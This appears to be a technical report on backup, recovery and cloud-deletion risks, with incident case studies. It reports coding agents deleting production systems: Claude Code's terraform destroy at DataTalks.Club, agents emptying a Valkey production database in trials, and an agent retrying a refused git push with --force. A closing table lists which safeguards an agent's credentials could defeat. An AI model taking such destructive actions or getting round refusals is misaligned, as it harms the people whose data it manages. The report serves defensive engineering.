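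A database cannot roll back a committed transaction. Database clients usually commit each statement automatically unless the user has opened a transaction, so an agent that sends a bare `DROP TABLE orders` to PostgreSQL cannot roll it back. Even an agent that opens a transaction may well commit its mistake, because the statements did what it intended.

### Logical dumps

A logical dump is an export of a database's contents, often as a script of statements that rebuild them. PostgreSQL's *pg_dump* makes a consistent export while people keep using the database. If the user picks one of its archive formats, a companion tool can later restore a single table, such as a shop's lost orders.

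A dump doesn't include changes made after it was taken, and a PostgreSQL dump also leaves out the user accounts that all databases on a server share. Kaya and colleagues found a similar gap on MySQL and MariaDB, where an administrator account created by the mistake was still there after they restored a dump of the application's databases. Accounts therefore need a separate check after this kind of restore.

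Loading a dump made with the `--clean` option over the live database is especially risky, because the script first drops everything it is about to recreate.

PostgreSQL's manual now says that `pg_dump` is generally the wrong choice for regular production backups, except in simple cases. Before version 18, the same page introduced it as a utility for backing up a database. Xata, a database company, quotes the developers as saying they made the change because some users were inadvertently relying on `pg_dump` as their main backup.

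### A base copy and a log of changes

A physical backup copies the files where a database stores its data. According to PostgreSQL's *File System Level Backup*, copying them with an ordinary file tool requires shutting down the server. PostgreSQL avoids the shutdown by combining the copy, called a base backup, with a log of changes.

The PostgreSQL server records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log, mainly so that it can repair itself after a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how to use this log for backups too. The log is split into files of normally 16 MB each, and a command chosen by the administrator copies every full file to an archive. During recovery, the server replays the archived log on a base backup, which is a copy of the data files. The replay also repairs any inconsistencies caused by changes to the files during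 copying. An engineer can restore the database to its state at any moment after the base backup finished by stopping the replay at that point.

The log records only changes, so it needs a base copy to apply them to. A log that begins on Monday may show that an order from Sunday was shipped, but it doesn't contain the order. MySQL's equivalent, the binary log, is on by default, which could give a team false confidence. Kaya and colleagues loaded their test shop with logging off and cleared the log before each trial, so the log could not rebuild what the agents destroyed. On a real server, it could rebuild lost data without a backup only if it still held the database's whole history. MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Binary Log* explains that the server also keeps these logs in the data directory by default, so deleting that directory destroys both the data and the logs.

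Log replay also depends on the type of base copy. PostgreSQL's log describes changes to files, so replay cannot start from a `pg_dump` export. MySQL replays its log by executing the data changes again, so a logical dump is enough.

Recovery needs an unbroken sequence of log files, and ordinary faults can leave a gap. PostgreSQL reuses a log file once the archive command reports success. If an agent silences a recurring error by making that command always report success, the server will discard log files that were never archived. The archive can also lag, because the server normally archives a log file only when it is full. A shop with few transactions might take hours to fill a 16 MB file, and a disk failure would lose the changes made in that time. A setting that closes the current file every minute or so limits this loss.

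Incremental backups save space by copying only the blocks that have changed, but each one depends on earlier backups. PostgreSQL has no built-in way to tell which earlier backups are still needed, so an agent that deletes old ones to free disk space can make newer ones unusable.

### Recovering a table dropped at 14:03

Suppose the shop runs PostgreSQL, takes a base backup at 02:00 and archives its log every minute. At 14:03:20 an agent mistakes the orders table for test data and drops it. The checkout starts failing, and staff close the site at 14:30. They could then proceed as follows:

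1. They save the live server's latest log files, some of which may not have reached the archive, and load the 02:00 backup onto a second server. PostgreSQL's method restores all the databases on a server together, so they cannot load only the orders table.
2. They find the time of the drop, perhaps in the agent's session log, and set the recovery target to 14:03:19. PostgreSQL by default includes a transaction that committed exactly at the target time, so using the drop's own timestamp would repeat the drop.
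3. They start the second server, which replays about 12 hours of changes.
4. The server pauses at the target so that staff can inspect the data. If they have stopped too early, they can set a later target and continue. If they have stopped too late, they must start again from the 02:00 backup.

The second server now has every order up to the drop, but none of the later changes to other tables. If nine customers registered and staff recorded four refunds between 14:03 and 14:30, the shop has to decide what to do with those records.

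| Choice | Registrations and refunds | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the shop to the second server | Lost | Entering them again, if anyone has a record |
| Copy the orders table back into the live database | Kept | Matching the refunds to their orders |
| Replay the log but skip the drop (MySQL) | Kept | Resolving later statements that no longer fit |

Switching servers is the simplest choice and gives the shop a consistent database. Copying the table back keeps the later work but can leave contradictions. For example, a refund normally also marks the order as refunded, but at 14:10 there was no order to mark, so the restored order still appears as paid.

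MySQL's *Point-in Time Recovery Using Event Positions* gives an example of the last option. The drop lies between positions 232 and 355 in the log, so the engineer replays the log up to 232 and then resumes from 355. MySQL advises using positions because selecting by clock time is more likely to miss events. Skipping the drop can still cause conflicts later in the replay. If the agent had noticed the failing checkout and created a new, empty orders table at 14:10, the replay would try to create a table that already existed. PostgreSQL's recovery settings let an engineer choose where to stop the replay, but not which change to skip.

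Switching to the second server doesn't have to be final. After each such recovery, PostgreSQL starts a new timeline, a series of log files with its own number, so the new log does not overwrite the old one. If the shop later needs the four refunds, staff can recover another copy to 14:29 on the original timeline and read them there.

### Replicas and delayed replicas

By default, a PostgreSQL replica applies the main server's changes as soon as possible, so there is no time to stop it from repeating a mistaken drop.

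A delayed replica applies each change after a set delay. In Amazon's managed database service, RDS, the delay can be up to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL*. MySQL's *Delayed Replication* gives an example of one week. The delay defaults to zero in both systems, so this protection exists only if someone has set it up.

With a two-hour delay, the shop's replica would still show the data from 12:30 when staff closed the site at 14:30. They could pause it, set the target to 14:03:19 and let it catch up to that point. It would have to replay about an hour and a half of changes instead of 12 hours' worth, and staff wouldn't have to transfer the whole database first.

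A delayed replica only helps if someone notices the mistake before the delay runs out. Staff can also undo the protection if they treat the incident as a server failure and respond in the usual way, by promoting the replica to main server. Promoting a delayed replica on RDS immediately applies all the waiting changes, including the drop.

### Disk snapshots

A snapshot of a running database's disk resembles what a power cut would leave behind, and the database can normally repair it from its log. In *Backups with filesystem snapshots*, a reply on a PostgreSQL mailing list, Mullane (2025) called backing up this way safe, with a caveat, but not particularly recommended. It can go wrong when the data and the log are on different disks. PostgreSQL's manual, as quoted in *File system snapshots for multiple file systems*, requires the snapshots of both disks to be simultaneous, which some systems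 cannot guarantee.

A snapshot from noon would survive the 14:03 drop, but it holds only the old versions of data that has since changed. If 2 GB of a 300 GB database have changed, the snapshot stores those 2 GB as they were at noon and relies on the original disk for the other 298 GB. If an agent deletes that disk, the 298 GB are lost, and so are the 2 GB if they were on the same disk. Full backups are also lost if they are on the deleted disk, as happened at the company PocketOS.

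### Staging environments and how they leak

Staging contains damage only while the agent cannot reach production, and it reveals mistakes only if the test resembles the real thing.

Shared credentials are one way an agent working in staging can damage production. If the same password opens both databases, production is safe only as long as the agent connects to the right address. Shared keys to outside services carry a similar risk. For example, a shop's staging copy that holds the live email key can send real customers false cancellation notices.

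An agent can also connect to the wrong database. A program finds its database through a connection string, a line of settings that usually contains the database's address, name and login details. An agent that copies this line from the wrong file will run its staging clean-up on production. Kaya and colleagues saw a similar mistake on Valkey, an in-memory database. Production was in database 0, where every connection starts, and staging was in database 1. The agents had been told this, but in 23 trials they emptied production by running a command meant for staging without switching databases first.

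The researchers had put both environments on one server, and separate servers would have prevented that particular slip. Their scripted tests suggest a more general problem, though. Neither restricted permissions nor a filter for destructive commands stopped a staging clean-up that ran against production, because it used only ordinary deletions that the account was allowed to make. The deletions would have failed if the account had had no access to production.

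Even a well-isolated staging environment can give a false result if its data is unrepresentative. Suppose every test order has a whole-number total, and an agent writes a migration that stores totals as integers. The migration passes in staging but rounds away the cents on real orders in production. A small staging database would also fail to reveal problems of scale, such as a migration that takes a second on 200 rows but blocks checkout for an hour on several million.

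### Database branches

Some database services offer branches, which are writable copies of a database that an agent can use instead of a staging environment. A branch typically shares its unchanged data with the original and stores only its own changes, so it takes little time or space to create. The agent can run a migration on real data in the branch, and if the agent drops a table there, the developer can delete the branch and make another.

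Branching a production database largely solves the problem of unrepresentative data, but it gives the agent real customer records, which it could leak. The other weaknesses of staging remain. The agent still needs a connection string that points to the branch, and a key that can manage branches may also be able to delete the original database. A branch that shares storage with the original also does not replace an independent backup.

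Database branches also differ from git branches in that developers generally don't merge the rows back. Instead, they rerun the tested migration on production. Customers have kept adding and changing data there since the branch was made, so a migration that worked on the branch can still fail.

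## Cloud resources and encryption keys that cannot be brought back

An agent with access to a team's cloud account can delete servers, disks, networks and whole databases. Many teams manage these with Terraform, a tool that can delete all of them with one command.

### How Terraform decides what to delete

HashiCorp's Terraform is an infrastructure-as-code tool. A team writes text files, called the configuration, that describe the servers, networks and databases it wants, and Terraform creates those resources through the cloud provider. Terraform also writes a state file, which links each entry in the configuration to a real object. In an example from *Purpose of Terraform State*, the state links an entry named "foo" to the server with the ID `i-abcd1234`.

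The command `terraform plan` lists what Terraform would create, change or delete to make the real objects match the configuration, and `terraform apply` makes those changes. If Terraform's state lists an object that the configuration no longer mentions, Terraform plans to delete it. `terraform destroy` deletes every object that Terraform manages for that configuration. HashiCorp's page *terraform destroy command* recommends it for cleaning up temporary development systems and says people typically don't want to destroy long-lived production objects.

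By default, the state is an ordinary file in the folder where the user runs Terraform. As a guide from the infrastructure company Spacelift points out, `terraform destroy` affects only the objects in the current state file. The same command in the same folder can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on which file is there. Suppose a shop's production system already exists and a developer runs Terraform from a new laptop:

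| State file in the folder | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tries to create a duplicate of everything | Deletes nothing |
| A new one that lists only the duplicates | Changes nothing | Deletes the duplicates |
| The old one that lists production | Changes nothing, if production matches the configuration | Deletes production and leaves the duplicates |

According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform updates its state to match the real infrastructure before each operation. This doesn't catch the mistake in the last row, because the production objects listed in the old file exist.

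Terraform also removes some of the obstacles that slow down deletion by hand. A person may have to work out the right order by trial and error, such as deleting servers before the network they sit on. Terraform's state file records these dependencies, so Terraform can delete a whole system in an order that works.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club is an online community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production system behind its course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev, who founded the community and teaches Terraform, describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

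Grigorev was moving another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform's Terraform project. He told Claude Code to use the existing project because sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Terraform commands for the new site could then also affect the course platform.

At about 22:00 he started deploying from a new laptop. He assumed that the state file was in cloud storage, but it was still on his old computer, so Terraform planned to create everything again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it was already applying the plan by the time he noticed. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

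Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across, including the production state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the remaining duplicates, which would have been sensible before it unpacked the archive. Grigorev thought the state still listed only the duplicates, so he let the command run. At about 23:00 it deleted the database, the network and the servers.

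Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for approval, but this command ran with automatic approval. Someone reading the list might still have missed the mistake, because the duplicates came from the same configuration as production and so probably had the same names in Terraform, differing mainly in their identifiers.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 02:00. The AWS console showed that the last backup had run, but he couldn't find the backup itself. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS confirmed that it had deleted the database and all its snapshots, as the request had specified. Its staff then found a snapshot that wasn't visible from Grigorev's account, and they finished restoring it at about 22:00 the next day. One table in the recovered database had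 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything. But if AWS used the 02:00 snapshot, up to 21 hours of submissions would have been missing, and he doesn't discuss this.

While he waited, he rebuilt the servers and network from the Terraform configuration. This went fairly quickly but couldn't bring back the students' work. He expected that, without AWS's hidden copy, the loss would be permanent for older courses.

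### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev started adding safeguards before he had the data back. He moved the state file to S3, AWS's file storage service, so that it no longer depended on one laptop. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and gave the new website its own Terraform project. He also stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands, and now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

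A nightly script also exports the latest backup to S3 as files independent of both the database and Terraform's state. If someone deletes these files, S3 keeps their earlier versions.

Grigorev's daily restore test goes further than most small projects probably would. At about 03:00, an hour after the automated backup, a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then runs a query that counts the rows in one table. If the query works, the program stops the new database but keeps it, so he pays only for storage. It then deletes the previous day's copy.

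The test checks every night that the backup loads. It also leaves a recent copy that Grigorev can start if production fails, which should take far less than 24 hours. However, a row count wouldn't reveal silent corruption, such as homework attached to the wrong students.

Grigorev kept a single AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. His safeguards should survive another mistaken `terraform destroy`, but with everything in one account, an agent with his full credentials could probably still delete the exported files and the spare database. He told Rootly that he accepts this trade-off. For anything more serious, he argues, an agent should have no access to production, because a capable agent can get around a blocked command.

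### What survives the deletion of a cloud database

Amazon's RDS makes automated backups, and users can also take snapshots manually. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups immediately unless the request specifies otherwise, but manual snapshots remain. AWS also takes a final snapshot unless the request disables it, so Grigorev's Terraform settings presumably did.

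When Terraform deletes an Amazon RDS database, it also deletes the automated backups by default. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer there found this surprising and proposed that GitLab's own deployment tool keep the backups by default. Terraform also leaves deletion protection off by default, according to a copy of its documentation published by OpenFabr. This setting makes AWS refuse to delete a database, and it is on by default for databases created in AWS's web console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. A database that an agent creates with Terraform may therefore have less protection than one that a person sets up by hand.

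Users who delete a database can choose to keep its automated backups, which expire after the retention period that applied at the time of deletion. A final snapshot doesn't expire, so AWS recommends taking one even if the automated backups are kept.

Some other copies survive by default when a database is deleted. AWS keeps automated backups that it has already copied to another region, even if the user chose not to retain backups. It also turns a replica in the same region into an independent database. Dropping a table from the original database also drops it from the replica, but the replica can survive the deletion of the whole database server. However, `terraform destroy` would delete both if they were in the same Terraform state.

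AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what happens if none of these copies exist. *DeleteDBInstance* describes the loss of automated backups as final, but elsewhere AWS tells customers to contact support immediately because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Grigorev's recovery fits the second description, but AWS doesn't guarantee it. The hosting company Railway has a shorter but more explicit window, a 48-hour soft delete.

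### Why extra copies don't help after a key is destroyed

Companies often encrypt their cloud databases, disks and backups with a key stored in a key management service. The service encrypts and decrypts data on request, so programs can use the key without holding it.

Suppose the shop encrypts its database, snapshots and nightly backups under the same key. If an agent destroys that key, the copies will still exist, but nobody will be able to read them, however many there are. The shop could recover only from a copy that was unencrypted or encrypted under a different key. A logical dump contains readable rows when the database exports it, so the shop could encrypt the dump with a second key and keep that key somewhere else.

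It can be hard to tell whether a key is still needed. AWS does not track how much data a key has encrypted, so customers have to work this out from past usage. An agent that deletes seemingly unused keys to save money might remove one that protects only last year's archive. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* advises customers to disable a key first and watch for errors. If a process uses the key once a quarter, they should keep it disabled until the process has run successfully.

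Customers can rebuild a few keys. If they imported a key into Google Cloud and kept the original, they can import it again. AWS allows this for some types of key, but not for the symmetric keys that commonly protect stored data. AWS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key to that particular key, so a new key made from the same material can't decrypt it.

### Waiting periods for key destruction

The three largest cloud providers all have waiting periods before they destroy a key. The figures below come from AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud's *Key version states*.

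| Provider | Possible wait | Default | Can a customer shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | Yes, but not below 7 days |
| Google Cloud | 24 hours to 120 days for most keys | 30 days | Only when creating the key |
| Microsoft Azure | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | Yes, by purging the key, unless purge protection is on |

During the wait, the key doesn't work, but an authorised user can still cancel the deletion. The team may notice in time because something breaks, but a system that is already running may not break immediately. In AWS's key management service, the main key typically protects a second key, called a data key, which encrypts the data itself. A running server may already have its data key and not need the main key again until it restarts. If the shop keeps its database on an encrypted disk and restarts the server every six weeks, the database could run normally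 throughout the 30 days and then fail permanently at the next restart.

AWS lets customers set an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion, but this alarm would stay silent for the same reason. AWS also logs when someone schedules a deletion, and an alert based on that log entry would give the shop almost the full 30 days to respond.

Infrastructure-as-code tools such as Terraform can destroy keys as part of a larger clean-up. Google warns that when Terraform destroys a Google Cloud key, any data encrypted with it will be irrecoverable, and strongly recommends a Terraform setting that prevents accidental destruction. Google Cloud's usual waiting period presumably still applies. On Azure, however, when Terraform destroys a key vault, where keys are stored, it also purges the vault by default, according to a HashiCorp contributors' guide. If the agent's credentials allow purging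 and purge protection is off, `terraform destroy` could therefore skip the 90-day wait.

In one of its security rules, the monitoring company Datadog also suggests a shorter wait for AWS keys, such as 10 days, because someone might misuse a compromised key before its deletion. This reasoning looks weak, since nobody can use a key that is awaiting deletion without first cancelling the deletion. An agent asked to fix every warning from a security scan might still follow the rule and leave the team 20 fewer days to notice a mistake.

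There seems to be no public case of a coding agent destroying a managed encryption key, so the risk is inferred from how these services work, and there is no evidence of how often it happens. Waiting periods may have let people cancel mistaken deletions before they did any harm, or few agents may have had the necessary permission.

### Which safeguards the same credentials can switch off

Grigorev's agent did not have to get past any safeguard, so the database would probably have survived if AWS had simply refused to delete it. But agents sometimes try another way after a refusal, like the one that retried a rejected git push with plain `--force`. The main question, as with an independent copy, is whether the agent can use its own credentials to get past the safeguard. The table assumes that the agent has an administrator's credentials for the account that holds the database.

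| Safeguard | Can those credentials defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Terraform setting that prevents destruction | Yes, by editing the configuration |
| Deletion protection in AWS | Yes, by changing one setting, without an outage |
| Final snapshot | Yes, by skipping it or deleting it later |
| Retained automated backups | Yes, with one command |
| Versioned files in S3 | Usually, by deleting the old versions too |
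| Hidden copy held by AWS | Probably not, but AWS doesn't guarantee that it exists |
| Waiting period for an AWS or Google Cloud key | They can't skip the minimum wait, but they can start it |
| Purge protection in Azure | No |
| Backup in a separate account | Only if they also give access to that account |

Azure's purge protection is the strictest of these settings. Once it is on, neither administrators nor Microsoft can turn it off or override it. It is off by default, so someone has to enable it before an accident.

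A team can also deny the agent permission to delete retained backups or schedule a key's deletion, because these operations are separate from ordinary database work. Deletion protection is harder to secure this way because the AWS command that turns it off also changes a database's other settings, such as its size, and an agent that manages databases may well need that command.

A separate account avoids this problem, and a separate provider also protects against the first provider's mistakes. The Australian pension fund UniSuper had backups with a second provider when Google Cloud deleted its systems. An encrypted backup also needs a key outside the agent's reach. On AWS, the shop could copy its backups to a second account and re-encrypt them with a key there. AWS does not let anyone schedule a key's deletion from another account.

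## Mass deletions by people and scripts, and how long recovery took

Grigorev got his course platform back after about 23 hours. People and ordinary scripts have deleted many production systems without any AI involved, and recovery has taken from a few hours to two weeks. One of the best-documented cases happened at GitLab, which hosts git repositories and their issue trackers and discussions.

### The wrong server at GitLab

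In January 2017, GitLab.com kept its data in one main PostgreSQL database, with a replica on a second server that could take over if the first failed. On the evening of 31 January, the load on the database rose sharply. GitLab attributed this partly to spam and partly to a background job that was deleting an employee's account because a troll had reported it for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC, the replica was too far behind to catch up because it needed log files that the main server had already discarded and GitLab had not archived.

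Engineers therefore had to empty the second server's data directory and copy the whole database across again. One of them emptied it, but the copying program then seemed to hang. It was waiting for the main server to start sending data, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't make this clear. At about 23:30 an engineer guessed that leftover files were causing the trouble and tried to delete the directory again, but deleted the main server's data directory by mistake.

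He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command. By then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to the account GitLab (2017) published the next day. It was late and he had planned to stop work earlier, but he stayed on when the second server failed.

The engineers then looked for a copy to restore:

| Copy | What they found | Reason | Why nobody had acted sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
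| Second database server | No data | An engineer had emptied it earlier that night | Emptying it was part of the repair |
| Daily `pg_dump` export to Amazon's S3 storage | An empty storage folder | The export program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6 | A mail server had rejected the error emails |
| Disk snapshots in Microsoft's Azure cloud | None of the database | GitLab had turned them on only for other servers | Staff assumed that the other backups were enough |
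| Daily disk snapshot for staging | A usable copy, almost 24 hours old | It worked as intended, but GitLab had meant it for testing | – |

The export failed because it ran on a different server from the database, without the data directory that GitLab's software checked to choose the version of `pg_dump`. The software fell back on the older version and stopped with an error. It emailed a warning each time, but the receiving server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. Anyone who tried to restore an export would have found the empty folder at once, but GitLab had made no one responsible for testing restores.

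### Six hours lost instead of 24

By chance, an engineer had made a newer copy at 17:20, about six hours before the deletion, by loading an extra snapshot of production into staging to get fresh data for a load test. This cut the loss from almost 24 hours of work to about six. Even a working daily export might have been older. The Cabinet Office advises keeping production data out of staging for good privacy reasons, but a team that followed this advice would not have had the copy.

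GitLab's staging database ran on cheap, slow disks, and copying the data back took up most of the outage. The database also lacked customers' webhooks (automatic messages to other programs), which GitLab removes from staging so that tests don't trigger them. Engineers had to recover the webhooks from a second copy of the snapshot. They finished at about 18:00 on 1 February, roughly 18 and a half hours after the deletion.

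GitLab estimates that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts. The git repositories were on separate servers and survived, so GitLab could recreate the missing projects from them, but without their issues or merge requests (proposals to add code).

Afterwards, GitLab began taking hourly snapshots and started work on automatic restore tests. It put less effort into blocking dangerous commands, because a safer deletion command would not protect against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

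### Atlassian's 14-day recovery

Atlassian sells Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. On 5 April 2022, one of its scripts deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes (Atlassian, 2022). The company had meant to remove only an outdated app from those sites. The team requesting the removal supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app, and the deletion service accepted either kind without a warning.

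The script had passed several checks. Reviewers checked which service it called, but not what the identifiers referred to. Testing in staging could not reveal the mistake because those identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites succeeded because staff had collected that list before the misunderstanding. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. A customer complained eight minutes after the script started, while it was still running, but staff did not connect the complaint to the script until 52 minutes after it finished.

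Atlassian could return its databases to any moment in the previous 30 days, and it reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But recovery took three days for the first customers and two weeks for the last.

Recovery was slow because each Atlassian database holds the records of many customers, most of whom were unaffected. Atlassian knew how to restore every customer into a new environment and regularly restored single sites, but it had no procedure for restoring hundreds of sites into databases that other customers were using.

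Engineers first created a new site for each deleted one. The new sites had new identifiers, so the engineers had to replace the old identifiers throughout the customers' records and in third-party apps. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and would have taken three weeks in total. On 9 April they proposed recreating the sites under their old identifiers. That removed over half the steps, and they restored 771 of the 883 sites this way between 14 and 17 April.

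Working by hand also led to mistakes. For 57 customers restored early on, staff used older copies of some databases and had to recover the missing changes later. More than 450 support engineers helped check restored sites before customers got them back.

### UniSuper's deleted private cloud

The pension fund UniSuper, which has more than 600,000 members, ran many of its systems in a private cloud, a set of machines that Google Cloud reserved for it. In 2024, Google's system automatically deleted this private cloud. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's operators set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool filled in a one-year term, and the deletion followed when that term ended. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not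 requested this one, so it received no warning.

UniSuper's outage began on 3 May 2024, as Capital Brief reported, and members could log in again from 9 May. UniSuper's chief executive said members would at first see balances from 29 April, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024). The balances were still out of date on the Monday after logins resumed, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Google Cloud Accidentally Deletes Australian Superannuation Fund's Data*.

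UniSuper had duplicated its systems in a second location, but the deletion removed both copies. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said that backups held by another provider had reduced the loss. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) concluded that without them the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google. That is doubtful, because Google later reported that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, also survived and helped the recovery. Those backups may have survived because they were in a separate service from the deleted private cloud.

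A second provider would still help if a company lost access to its whole account. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that this happened to Railway in May 2026, when Google Cloud blocked it.

### Research files lost at Kyoto University

Backups helped less at Kyoto University. The university's *Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that a faulty backup program deleted about 34 million files (77 TB) belonging to 14 research groups from its supercomputer's storage between 14 and 16 December 2021.

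Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, took full responsibility in a letter that The Stack translated. The backup script contained a command to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE revised the script, partly to give a variable a clearer name, and overwrote the old version while it was running. The computer reads such a script piece by piece as it runs, so it switched to the new version partway through. Because the variable had no value at that point, the command deleted old research files instead of old logs.

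The deletion lasted about 43 hours. It skipped files changed since 3 December, so the researchers' current work stayed in place, which may explain why nobody noticed sooner.

Four of the 14 groups could not restore their files from backup. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that 25 million files, or 28 TB, had no backup, and that about 8 TB of research data was permanently lost.

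The other ten groups may have been lucky with the timing. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* explains that the backup was a second storage area that the university periodically matched to the first. If someone deleted a file from the original, the next backup deleted it from the copy too. The university now keeps deleted files for about a week. It suspended these backups until 31 January while it fixed the program, so for over six weeks new work had no backup unless researchers copied it themselves.

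### Cases with shorter outages

DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, recovered from a similar accident in five hours. In April 2017 an automated test set up with production credentials deleted its main database. According to DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017), staff confirmed the deletion within three minutes and began recovery from a delayed replica seven minutes later. They lost no data. Copying and loading the database took nearly all of the five hours, so recovery was slow even though staff knew what had happened and had an ideal copy.

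The project-tracking service Linear was offline for an hour in January 2024, but recovering the data took two days. Lallo (2024), in *Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024*, describes a migration that was supposed to empty two new tables. Its author added the option `CASCADE` to remove linked test data, but `CASCADE` also empties every table that refers to the ones named in the command. The migration deleted comments, notifications and issue descriptions. Several engineers had reviewed the change without spotting the problem, and copies saved on users' devices hid the damage for half an hour.

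Linear restored a backup that was about five hours old by the time the site went offline. Point-in-time recovery could have returned the database to the moment just before the migration, saving more than two of those five hours of changes. The team had never tested it, so they used the daily backup, which they had often restored. They recovered over 99% of the missing changes from a separate log that Linear uses to keep users' devices up to date. People who had signed up during the five hours had to sign up again.

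In 2012, a Google Music program that removed tracks after users deleted them also removed about 600,000 tracks that it should have kept. Google was slow to detect the fault, and the first complaint came a month later. Google had about 436,000 of the tracks on tape. It brought more than 5,000 tapes back from storage by truck and restored those tracks in just under seven days. The program had deleted the other 161,000 before Google backed them up. Most were shop purchases or promotional tracks that Google could supply again, and it instructed users' computers to upload the rest.

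### Recovery times compared

| Case | Cause | What it deleted | Time to restore | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean, 2017 | A test used production credentials | The main database | 5 hours | None |
| GitLab, 2017 | An engineer was on the wrong server | About 300 GB of database files | 18.5 hours | About 6 hours of database changes |
| Linear, 2024 | A migration emptied linked tables | Comments, notifications and descriptions | 1 hour offline, then 2 days to recover changes | Under 1% of 5 hours' changes, plus new accounts |
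| UniSuper, 2024 | A blank field set a one-year term | Hundreds of virtual machines | 6 days until members could log in | No published figure |
| Google Music, 2012 | A deletion program had a timing fault | About 600,000 tracks | 7 days for tracks on tape, longer for uploads | None reported |
| Atlassian, 2022 | A script received the wrong identifiers | 883 customer sites | 3 to 14 days | At most 5 minutes of data |
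| Kyoto University, 2021 | HPE replaced a script while it was running | 34 million files | No date in the university's notices | About 8 TB of research data |

The amount of data lost is a poor guide to the length of the outage. Atlassian lost almost no data but had the longest known outage in the table. It met its recovery point objective of one hour but missed its recovery time objective. GitLab lost far more work but was back the next day, because it could replace the whole database with one copy.

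Linear and Atlassian both stored many customers' records together in shared databases. Linear could restore everyone from the same backup because the migration had damaged tables that all its customers used, and the company had a log from which to recover their later work. At Atlassian, more than 99.6% of customers and users were unaffected, and restoring everyone to an earlier point would have erased their new work. An agent that damages one customer's records in a shared database creates Atlassian's problem on a smaller scale, and a team that has only practised full restores may have no quick way to repair the damage.

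Several of the copies that failed were meant to protect against broken hardware rather than mistaken deletions. GitLab's second server and UniSuper's second location could take over if a machine or building failed, and Kyoto University described its mirror as protection against failures. Atlassian's replicas, kept for the same purpose, could take over within two minutes.

The deletions at Atlassian and UniSuper also removed data and systems that the companies needed for recovery. UniSuper lost its duplicate systems. Atlassian's script deleted customers' contact details, so the company did not know whom to contact. The script also deleted their site addresses, and Atlassian's support form rejected anyone without a valid one, so many customers could not report that their site was missing.

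### Which accidents become public

The table probably makes recovery look slower than it usually is, because companies mostly publish post-mortems about failures that customers noticed. If someone deletes a database table and a colleague restores it in ten minutes, there is usually nothing to explain publicly. Google mentions that soft deletion has several times saved users of one of its storage services from much worse losses, but the two recoveries it describes at length were both very large. There may also be some bias the other way, since a small company that loses everything could close without publishing an explanation.

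Short summaries can also exaggerate the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists Grigorev's data as lost, although AWS had restored the database within a day.

Google's study of 19 of its own recoveries avoids some of this bias. Among the losses users could see, the most common cause was a software bug that deleted data or broke the links between records. The published cases in the table fit this pattern. In all of them except GitLab's, where a person typed the command, a program deleted the data, often long after someone had written or configured it.

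### What an agent would change

An agent's speed would have made little difference to the deletion at GitLab. The engineer stopped the command almost immediately and still lost nearly everything, and the command would have run no faster if an agent had issued it. An agent's speed matters more between commands, because it leaves people less time to object. Grigorev's agent was already creating duplicate resources when he noticed that the plan was far too long.

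Agents probably increase the risk of accidents like DigitalOcean's, because they run tests often and use whatever credentials they find on the machine. GitHub's *Today's Outage* reports that the company's test suite deleted and rebuilt the database before every run, and that a configuration error pointed it at production. Clean-up programs carry the same risk. In 2016, someone ran a program for deleting development environments on the British government's production hosting platform. *Incident Report* (2016) gives the outage as 46 minutes, but users then had to upload their applications again, and the platform's staff didn't tell them they could until nearly three days later.

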